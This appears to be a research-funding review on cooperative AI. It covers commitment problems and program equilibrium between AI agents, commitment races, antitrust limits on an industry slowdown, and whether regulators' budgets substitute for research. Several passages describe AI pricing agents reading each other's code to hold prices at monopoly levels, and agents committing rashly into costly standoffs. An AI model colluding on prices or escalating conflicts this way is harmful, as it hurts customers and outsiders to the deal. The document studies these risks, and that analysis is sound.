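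That experiment tested only the target of the threats. The next step, which Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest, is to measure how much other agents can extract from a model with a surrogate goal. If the threatening agents could choose between threatening fake reviews and threatening to burn money, the test would also show how often they choose to threaten burning money.

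## What is still missing on commitments between AI systems?

A surrogate goal protects its owner only if threateners believe that the agent has it. Ordinary deals also depend on trust, because one side often has to act first. An AI system that could make believable promises might settle disputes that would otherwise end in a fight. It could also hold a cartel together, or win a standoff by making itself unable to back down.

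### Why two sides fight when both would gain from a deal

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war destroys things they both want. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning it in a war, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth, on average, 60 − 10 = 50 to the first state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. A peaceful division of 60 to 40 would leave both better off.

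One of Fearon's explanations for war is the commitment problem. Suppose the first state is arming, and by next year it would win a war 90% of the time. War would then be worth nothing to the second state, so the first could demand nearly all the territory. The first state can promise today to accept 60, but nothing will force it to keep that promise next year. The second state therefore does better to fight now for an expected 30, and both end up 10 worse off than they would have been under a 60–40 split.

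Thomas Schelling's point that giving up the freedom to back down can be an advantage applies to promises as well as threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he counted the right to be sued among a company's legal privileges, because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. He also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, and Schelling suggested making that promise believable by having the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail.

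People can seldom prove that they have tied their own hands. Software might do better, since the other side can sometimes read it.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose the agents of two firms have agreed to swap data files. Each can send the real file or a worthless fake, and they will never deal with each other again. Their payoffs are:

| | Second sends the real file | Second sends a fake |
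|---|---|---|
| First sends the real file | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First sends a fake | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets more by sending a fake, whatever the other does, so both send fakes and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would each get if neither did.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the rules of this game in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each owner submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. One owner might submit a program that sends the real file if the other's code matches its own exactly, and a fake otherwise. If both submit this program, each earns 3. If one submits anything else, that owner receives a fake and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The programs cooperate in a single meeting, without a court or any chance to retaliate later.

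Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets more than it could secure against a hostile opponent (here, 1), including unfair ones. For example, if the second agent always sends the real file and the first sends a fake half the time, the first averages 4 and the second 1.5, and neither gains by leaving the arrangement. So even when the programs are perfectly readable, their owners can still disagree about which arrangement to choose.

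The arrangement also fails if one owner renames a variable or adds a comment, because the two programs' texts no longer match and both agents send fakes. Rival firms would have to install identical programs, which they could hardly do without agreeing on the text first.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced text matching with logical proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different ways. Each needs a proof about the other, but Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. It says that if a system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", then it can prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists and both can find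 it.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that averages 100 levels, until one cooperates outright and every level above copies it. A program that always sends fakes would get the real file from Oesterheld's program only 1% of the time, for an average payoff of 1.04.

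Both methods suit short programs better than language models. Nobody can prove much about what a network with billions of learned numbers will do. Simulation is more feasible, but a firm would have to give its rival a working copy of its agent, including its private instructions. The rival could then search that copy for weaknesses. The rival would also need to know that the copy matched the agent it was about to deal with.

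### Commitment races

The ability to bind oneself can also cause conflict. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, an agent that dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1, but each loses 9 if both dare. An agent that binds itself to dare, and lets the other know in time, can expect the other to swerve, because 1 is better than −9. Each agent therefore gains by committing first. If both commit before hearing from each other, each loses 9, although neither would have dared if it had known the other was committed.

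Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races Problem*. He worried that agents would commit before thinking the matter through, because thinking takes time.

Speed can make the race worse. Suppose each agent commits to daring at a random moment in the next ten seconds, unless it has already heard that the other has done so, and news of a commitment takes one second to arrive. The chance of a crash is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and each agent gets an average payoff of about 0.7. If faster agents choose their moments within two seconds instead, but news still takes one second, the chance of a crash rises to 1 − 0.5² = 75% and the average payoff falls to −6. Either agent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by swerving.

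In a game of chicken, being good at predicting an opponent can be a disadvantage. An opponent who knows that the agent will foresee its choice can decide not to swerve and count on the agent to do so. The agent then has a reason to avoid predicting the opponent's choice, or to commit to its own before making the prediction.

All of this is theory, and nobody has documented a commitment race between deployed AI systems. The problem is also older than AI. The economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 how bargaining can break down when both sides try to commit to incompatible demands. Most wage negotiations still end without a strike, partly because people can usually back out of a rash commitment with some embarrassment, but a program that nobody can change cannot back out.

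### Ways to defuse the race

Agents can make their commitments conditional on what the other side does. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a rule of this kind for agents that disagree about what is fair. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one considers an even split fair while the other demands $6. If the first accepts that demand 80% of the time, the other gets 0.8 × $6 = $4.80 on average, which is less than the $5 it would get by asking for half. Four out of five deals still go through, whereas an agent that always refused would lose them all. But each refusal costs the first agent $4, and the rule does not deter an agent that expects the first to give in.

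A platform could also make commitments binding only after the other side has had time to receive them and respond. In the ten-second race, a two-second wait would reveal every clash while both agents could still withdraw. The agents would still have to settle who gives way. Someone would also have to run the platform, and two rival navies are unlikely to share one.

Renegotiation limits the damage once commitments have clashed. The previous section described the renegotiating programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues. Their 2024 paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about players' beliefs, players do best to accept renegotiation at least up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In this game of Chicken that payoff is 1, so two players who would have crashed get at least 1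 each instead of −9. The paper also proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more. The result assumes programs that can respond to each other's code, so it has the same problem with learned models.

### What existing institutions can check

A sceptic could argue that societies already have ways to make promises believable, and that AI agents can use them through their owners. This is largely true of contracts. Suppose the two firms swapping files sign a contract that imposes a fine of 3 for sending a fake file. Against an honest partner, sending a fake now earns 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 3 for sending the real file. Against a dishonest partner, it earns 1 − 3 = −2, compared with 0. Both agents therefore do best by being honest, without anyone having to read their code.

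Courts also refuse to enforce some promises, such as those extracted by extortion, whereas a purely technical device would enforce them as readily as an honest sale. But a court has to find the agent's owner, establish that the file was a fake, and collect the money. Contract law is therefore weak against agents that nobody can trace and against harms larger than the owner could pay for.

A financial clearing house reduces the risk of non-payment by standing between the buyer and seller of a futures contract. It takes a deposit, called margin, from each and asks for more as losses grow. It checks positions and collateral but does not need to know why anyone trades. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could demand deposits too, but would have to decide how large they should be. Clearing houses work this out mostly from past price movements, and sometimes get it wrong. When the Norwegian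 power trader Einar Aas defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in September 2018, the losses used up €107 million of a fund that other members had paid into. An AI agent's record may be a worse guide than past prices, since an update can suddenly change its behaviour.

Arms inspectors check physical objects. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. The nearest equivalent for AI is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from a model's file that changes if any number in the file changes. An inspector could use it to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed a test, but it would not show how that model behaves when its owner gives it new instructions.

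Smart contracts come closest to Tennenholtz's setting. They are programs on a blockchain that move money automatically when some condition is met. Anyone can usually inspect them, but inspection doesn't always prevent flaws from being exploited. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the public code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. A month later most of Ethereum's users agreed to override the blockchain's records and return the money, even though its rules were supposed to be unbreakable. A smart contract can hold an AI agent's deposit and release it when a delivery company reports that a parcel has arrived, but the agent normally runs elsewhere, so the contract controls only the money.

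None of these institutions can establish in advance what a learned model will do, and testing gives only limited assurance. If an agent keeps its promise in 1,000 independent tests, its developer can be 95% confident that it breaks no more than about 0.3% of its promises. That still allows about 30 breaches in 10,000 deals. The figure also holds only if the deals resemble the tests, and someone who profits from a breach will look for deals that differ from them.

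Most commerce doesn't require knowing whether an AI agent will keep its promises, because a large enough deposit gives its owner a reason to make sure it does. Research on believable promises between shopping agents would therefore mostly duplicate what escrow already does. Not knowing is a serious gap where no deposit could cover the harm or no court could seize the deposit, as between rival navies or with untraceable agents.

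### Promises that hold a cartel together

Better commitments would also help sellers keep prices high. In the repeated pricing game, a high price lasts only if sellers care enough about future profits to fear retaliation. Sellers wouldn't need to care about future profits if they set prices through programs that read each other's code. Each seller could submit the program "charge the monopoly price if every other program matches mine, and the competitive price otherwise". A seller who tried to undercut the others would face competitive prices in that same period, so even sellers who cared only about today's profit would keep the price high.

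A court would probably find an agreement easily among sellers who had installed identical code. It would have more difficulty if each seller had separately written a program that cooperates with any rival it predicts will do the same.

Cartels have long struggled to hold members to their commitments because courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argued in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019) that blockchains could make such agreements more stable. For example, members could lock up deposits, and a smart contract would take the deposit of anyone who cut prices.

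Commitment design needs to help agents refuse some promises, as well as keep the ones they make. Which promises they should refuse depends on how the deal would affect people outside it. Researchers who build commitment tools could start by testing them in simulated markets that include customers and measuring the effect on prices.

### Can AI developers agree to slow down?

The companies that build AI systems also face a commitment problem. Each may be willing to develop its models more slowly and test them for longer, but only if its rivals do the same. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

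Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the three steps of his plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into software by itself would have to pass certain safety tests before further development or release. These companies might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. The last step would bring in non-democratic countries.

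Companies can take the first step alone, and Anthropic has said it will. The second requires an agreement between competitors, and American law treats an agreement that does nothing but limit output as harshly as one to raise prices. Holland & Knight warn that if a court viewed an agreed slowdown this way, safety arguments would be unlikely to make it lawful. Companies that jointly funded safety research but set their own timetables would be in a much stronger legal position.

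US competition law leaves little room for an agreed slowdown. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that nobody may defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The defense of an agreed slowdown would rest on much the same argument.

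Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the companies on 18 September. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal when leading figures at the other three publicly endorsed proposals by Anthropic's Amodei on the day he published them, and that subscribers will get less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to each company slowing down by itself.

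An obvious weakness of the suit is that publicly praising a proposal does not settle how much any company will slow down, or what happens to one that doesn't. Even so, the suit supports a point Felstead (2025) made a year earlier in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter companies from working together on safety, even if their fears are unfounded.

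European law raises similar difficulties. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101, which carries fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. They thought careful drafting could keep such cooperation from raising serious concerns. Article 101 exempts agreements that bring enough benefits, but only if consumers get a fair share of them and the agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A slowdown joined by nearly every leading developer would be hard to reconcile with the last condition.

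### What the competition authorities have said

On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would shield established companies from challengers.

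The Justice Department has been more open. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its Antitrust Division, said he would consider "creative solutions" but would still pursue unlawful collaboration, Semafor reported in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 17 September his successor, Stanley Woodward, said the government was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to deal with AI. He offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern and said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

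The EU's antitrust chief said on 17 September that competition in AI reduces risk, and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, as Perlman reported in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026). European officials were already wary of the largest companies. In March Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said her staff were examining the whole AI industry, from computing infrastructure to applications, according to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*.

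Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable when the market leaders want to agree on a slowdown, because a slowdown could protect their lead as well as the public. It is much less persuasive when companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

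### Guidance, safe harbours and exemptions

Companies have had less official advice to rely on since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. People have proposed several ways to give them more certainty:

- **A policy statement.** In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They could say the same about AI safety. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.
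- **A business review letter.** Companies describe a specific plan, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it.
- **An existing safe harbour.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures from automatic condemnation, and those that notify the authorities risk only actual damages instead of treble damages. Holland & Knight consider this partial protection at best, and an agreement to do less research is hard to present as joint research.
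- **A new exemption.** Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Some senators tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

The first two would restrain only the agencies. Customers could still sue, although a judge might give weight to what the agencies had said. Only Congress can take away a private plaintiff's claim under federal antitrust law.

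Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred that the government regulate AI development in advance. Such regulation would also solve the developers' commitment problem, since a company that must obey the same rule as its rivals doesn't need to trust them.

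OpenAI does not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could begin without either, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

Research on how AI agents interact mostly needs the kind of cooperation that officials already accept. Finding out whether one company's agents collude with another's, or provoke them, requires putting both in the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but neither test required the two companies' agents to interact. By contrast, companies that agreed to a slowdown would risk treble damages, even though outsiders could check its terms, such as computing power and release dates, far more easily than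 they could check a model's future behaviour.

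## How much does existing coverage reduce the value of further funding?

Regulators spend far more than the groups that study how AI systems interact, but most of that money goes to other things. Their spending reduces the value of new research funding only to the extent that it covers the same work.

### What regulators spend

The four main American competition and market regulators together asked Congress for about $3 billion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, mostly for financial regulation. Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026) reports that the CFTC asked for $410 million, 12% more than the year before, and the SEC for $1.9 billion, 11% less. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) puts the SEC's proposed budget slightly higher, at $2.08 billion. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027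 Congressional Budget Justification* allots $213 million of the agency's $426.7 million request to competition, and the DOJ Antitrust Division's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* requests $244.8 million. The budgets of European and British regulators would add to the total.

Very little of this money is visibly for harms from interacting AI systems. The FTC splits its competition budget into seven activities plus support, none of them specific to AI or algorithmic pricing. A case against pricing agents would come under non-merger enforcement, which gets $47.4 million and 172 staff. That money also pays for cases about insulin prices, tractor repairs and employment contracts. If the FTC spent 5% of it on cases against pricing agents, they would get about $2.4 million.

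The DOJ Antitrust Division writes that it has devoted "significant resources" to assessing how new technologies, including AI, might harm competition, but it doesn't say how much. Its case against RealPage is one of several large civil cases, including those against Google, Apple and Visa. The division also has about 180 criminal investigations under way.

The CFTC wanted an extra $11 million for its Division of Data, according to FedScoop, and its chairman told a House committee that AI and surveillance tools would help it police markets. Regulators could use such tools to see more of what trading agents do, but the tools would not help anyone learn how to build safer agents.

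Spending on the risk of military escalation is harder to add up, because defence ministries do much of the relevant work in secret. The institutes that publish research on arms control are small. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, each spend at most a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and military AI is one of many subjects they cover.

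### What the research groups spend

The Cooperative AI Foundation spent £1.73 million (about $2.2 million) in 2024, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). If the FTC spent 5% of its non-merger enforcement money on pricing agents, it would match the foundation's total spending.

Nearly all of the Cooperative AI Foundation's income in 2024 came from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures, which has promised it $11.4 million over four years. Individual grants are modest. A researcher's largest source of support may be a few years' funding for a lab, such as the $500,000 the foundation gave Carnegie Mellon University for work between 2021 and 2025.

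In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk asks for $400,000 to meet its 2026 target budget but doesn't say how large that budget is. Only part of this money would pay for research on interactions between AI systems. The group plans to hire up to three people to study how language models take on malicious personas, which is mostly a problem within a single model.

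Adding the two organisations' budgets together would also count some money twice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Macroscopic Ventures among the center's funders, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has supported some of its research.

Public money may soon exceed what these charities spend. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has committed about £50 million to Scaling Trust, a programme on how AI agents can coordinate and negotiate securely on people's behalf. Even spread over five years, that is about £10 million a year, nearly six times what the Cooperative AI Foundation spent in 2024.

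### A small budget can hide a shortage of projects

The Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 grant applications in 2024 and funded three, for a total of £657,000. It ended the year with £2.72 million in cash, more than it spent that year, although its policy required only about £150,000. An extra donation in 2024 might therefore have stayed in the bank, regardless of what antitrust agencies were doing.

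A small budget doesn't by itself show that more money would do a lot of good, because the foundation may have lacked good proposals, or staff to find and improve them. It has since made its guidelines more specific, added grants for early-career researchers and planned to hire more staff, so these shortages may have eased.

The shortage was less obvious among students. The foundation judged about 45 of the 150 applications for its new PhD fellowship (30%) to be relevant and of high quality, and it offered 16 places, eight with full funding. A donor might therefore get more from paying for training than from adding to the grants budget, if the students can find supervisors.

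### A simple model of substitutes

Suppose that returns to research are logarithmic, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/R, where R is the total relevant spending. Let D be direct spending on AI interaction research, A be adjacent spending by regulators and others, and w be the share of adjacent spending that really substitutes for research. Then

R = D + wA,

and the next dollar is worth D ÷ (D + wA) of what it would be worth if none of the adjacent spending substituted for research.

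The table shows this calculation for $20 million of direct spending and $2 billion of adjacent spending. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

| Share that substitutes (w) | Total relevant spending (R) | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | Unchanged |
| 0.001 | $22 million | 91% |
| 0.01 | $40 million | One half |
| 0.1 | $220 million | One eleventh |

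Adjacent spending is a hundred times larger than direct spending in every row, but the amount by which it reduces the value of further funding ranges from nothing to more than 90%. Sceptics therefore can't show that further funding has little value by citing only the size of regulators' budgets.

We can estimate w by multiplying the share of the adjacent budget that concerns AI interaction by the share of that work that replaces research. If these shares are 4% and 25%, w is 0.01.

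Judging by the FTC's figures, 0.1 seems far too high for a competition agency. At that value, $21.3 million of the FTC's competition budget would substitute for research on AI interaction, equal to 45% of what the agency plans to spend on all enforcement outside mergers. Even 0.01 would require $2.1 million, and most FTC staff investigate companies and prepare lawsuits rather than design software. A value below 0.01 is more plausible, and in this example the next dollar would then keep more than half its value.

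Existing coverage reduces the value of the next dollar by a larger proportion when the direct field is smaller. If direct spending were only $5 million, a w of 0.01 would cut that value to a fifth, because $20 million of substitute work would raise total relevant spending from $5 million to $25 million. But the next dollar would still do more good than in the larger field, where the total would be $40 million.

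Donors can make almost any problem look neglected by defining it narrowly. Very few people work on surrogate goals for language models, for example, while many economists study collusion. The model partly protects against this, because if a donor leaves a group that does the same work out of direct spending, that group's budget belongs in adjacent spending with a w of 1, and R stays the same.

### How much substitution there is for each harm

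Trading cascades in stocks probably have the highest w, because an exchange can halt trading without knowing how to build a better agent, and central banks already run simulations of herding among AI investors. It is lower for bonds and currencies, which mostly trade without an exchange that can halt all trading at once, and for collusion between trading agents, which a halt does not address.

Trading halts also show that spending is an imperfect measure of coverage. A halt costs much less to run than an agency's lawyers cost in salaries, but it can prevent far more harm. Existing spending reduces the need for research only where it addresses the same harms, and a small amount spent on the right safeguard may replace a much larger amount of research funding.

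American agencies mostly lack the legal power to act on autonomous price collusion, and they spend their money on cases that depend on an agreement or shared data. The closest substitutes for alignment research are experiments run by economists and business schools, which appear in no agency's budget. So a donor who looked only at the FTC and the Justice Department would underestimate how much relevant work already exists.

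For escalation, diplomats' work on humanitarian law replaces almost none of the research on how AI advisers behave in a crisis. Hotlines and rules for encounters at sea can prevent some harm without such research. Defence ministries may also be testing their own AI advisers, but results that one country keeps secret don't make its adversary's systems safer.

Police and security firms do little to design AI agents that resist threats, but prosecutions and good backups can make such agents less necessary. Where the police cannot reach the extortionist and backups do not help, existing coverage probably reduces the value of further funding by almost nothing.

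Commitment design needs at least two estimates of the share of the problem that is already covered. The share is high for most shopping agents, which can already rely on contracts and deposits, and close to zero for rival navies or untraceable agents, which cannot. A donor who used one average for both would overvalue research on shopping agents and undervalue research on the others.

### When regulators need what researchers build

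The model has so far assumed that regulators' spending can only replace research, but that spending can also make research more useful. Suppose a new audit lets investigators recognise 30% of the colluding pricing agents they examine, instead of 10%. An authority that examines 10 such agents a year will catch two more of them, while one that examines 100 will catch 20 more, making the audit worth ten times as much to the second authority.

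A simple formula for such complements multiplies the two inputs:

benefit = √(T × E),

where T is spending on technical research and E is spending on the enforcement that uses it. The value of the next dollar of research is then ½√(E ÷ T). With T at $20 million, it is 0.25 when E is $5 million and 0.5 when E is $20 million. Quadrupling enforcement doubles the value of further research, while the earlier model would have predicted a fall.

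The DOJ Antitrust Division's situation is some evidence that agencies need outside help. The division reviewed 343 terabytes of data in fiscal 2025, more than twice as much as in 2022. Preparing documents for its lawyers to read often takes several weeks, and its leaders meet regularly to decide which files to load first. The division argues that it should have a dedicated data unit, as many other competition authorities do. An agency in this position is unlikely to invent its own audit for pricing agents.

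The division might also struggle to use an audit done by someone else. It estimates that manual processes take up to half of its staff's time on basic tasks. A research group that wants an agency to adopt its tool may have to provide training and support as well as a paper.

Lack of legal authority is a more basic limit on the benefit. Even with a perfect test for tacit collusion between separate agents, American prosecutors could not prosecute anyone without an agreement. E in the formula is therefore close to zero, and further research on detection achieves little through American enforcement. The CMA, however, could use the same test in a market investigation. Financial regulators that already require firms to test their algorithms could ask for better tests without a new law.

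The Cooperative AI Foundation's work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how a small research group can supply expertise that regulators need at low cost. The foundation joined the drafting process in 2024 and says that the drafters accepted most of its additions on multi-agent risks. This is the foundation's own account, and adding a risk to a list does not reduce it. Hammond and colleagues also hope that governance and technical work will complement each other.

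### Very small fields and slow regulators

Both formulas assume diminishing returns, but returns may not diminish in a very small field. Ten researchers can form 45 pairs to check each other's work or write a paper together, while 20 can form 190.

It is uncertain how far this applies to research on AI interaction. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation brought 38 people to a retreat for senior researchers and 46 to a summer school, and 197 people entered its contest to build more cooperative language-model agents. The field as a whole may therefore have grown past the point where each new person makes the others much more productive. New people may still have that effect in work on surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements, which only a handful of people study.

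Regulators' delays are another reason to fund research early. If regulators will take ten years to deal with some harm, research that makes a solution possible in four years prevents six years of harm, while research that takes nine prevents only one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) acknowledges that the foundation's projects typically take years to have a measurable impact, so regulators' delays are a good argument only for research that can make a solution possible before regulators act.

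Agencies' budgets don't suggest they will speed up soon. Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, about 10% less than the year before. The CFTC wants more staff and money, but Senator Adam Schiff said he did not expect Congress to provide the money, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets*. If the agency does grow, it will have to divide its attention among crypto, prediction markets and AI trading agents.

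### Paying for what economists already do

Alignment funders could easily pay for work that economists are already doing, such as another cheap pricing experiment in the usual simulated market. Some repetition is useful because the results so far conflict, but funders would probably learn more from an attempt to train a pricing agent that competes and still earns its owner a reasonable profit.

Funders can easily reduce the risk of duplicating existing work. The Cooperative AI Foundation already asks senior researchers to review grant applications as volunteers. It could ask an economist from a competition authority to review applications on pricing, and a central bank researcher to review those on trading. These reviewers would know of unpublished projects that a computer scientist might miss.

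Funders also risk being too strict about overlap with existing work. Economists and alignment researchers may run similar simulations for different reasons. Economists usually want to know how a market behaves with a given kind of agent, while alignment researchers usually want to know how to change the agent. A grant for the two to work together might look like duplication but produce work that neither would have done alone.

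### The best case on each side

The strongest sceptical argument is reconstructed here from what the fields do rather than taken from a named critic. The argument is that older institutions already work on pricing, trading and military crises, which supporters chose as examples because these harms are easy to explain. When those institutions succeed, they often make new AI designs unnecessary, as a trading halt does. Their failures usually come from a lack of legal power, company records or agreement between rival states, which a research grant cannot provide. The Cooperative AI Foundation's unspent cash also suggests that money was not its main constraint in 2024. A donor who cares about near-term harm might therefore do more by paying for better competition law or access to companies' data.

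Some people hold parts of this view. Nikhil Rathi of the Financial Conduct Authority has said he is not yet asking for new powers over AI. The Alignment Newsletter reviewer mentioned in the first section preferred that most donors fund other technical safety research. The reviewer's reason was how likely different AI failures were, not that regulators already covered the problem.

Hammond and colleagues argue that work on single AI systems will not necessarily address the risks from interacting ones. Two systems that each serve their owners faithfully can still conflict if the owners want different things. They attribute the lack of research partly to the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems so far and partly to the many unsolved problems with single agents. On this view, the field is small because the need for it is recent, so its size is not evidence that others have examined the problem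 and found it unimportant.

Supporters could also argue from budgets, though this argument is again a reconstruction. Regulators spend mostly on lawsuits, inspections and surveillance, so very little of their spending substitutes for research on building safer agents. Where a regulator can require safer designs, its spending makes that research more valuable. Developers can adopt a safer design without waiting for Congress, although the sceptic is right that a grant cannot change the Sherman Act.

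This argument is strongest for threats and commitments, where regulators do the least design work, but more funding there could also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk is drafting proposals that AI companies could adopt to make their systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. It is also studying when promoting these improvements might undermine them. A donor who funds the proposals has good reason to fund that research too.
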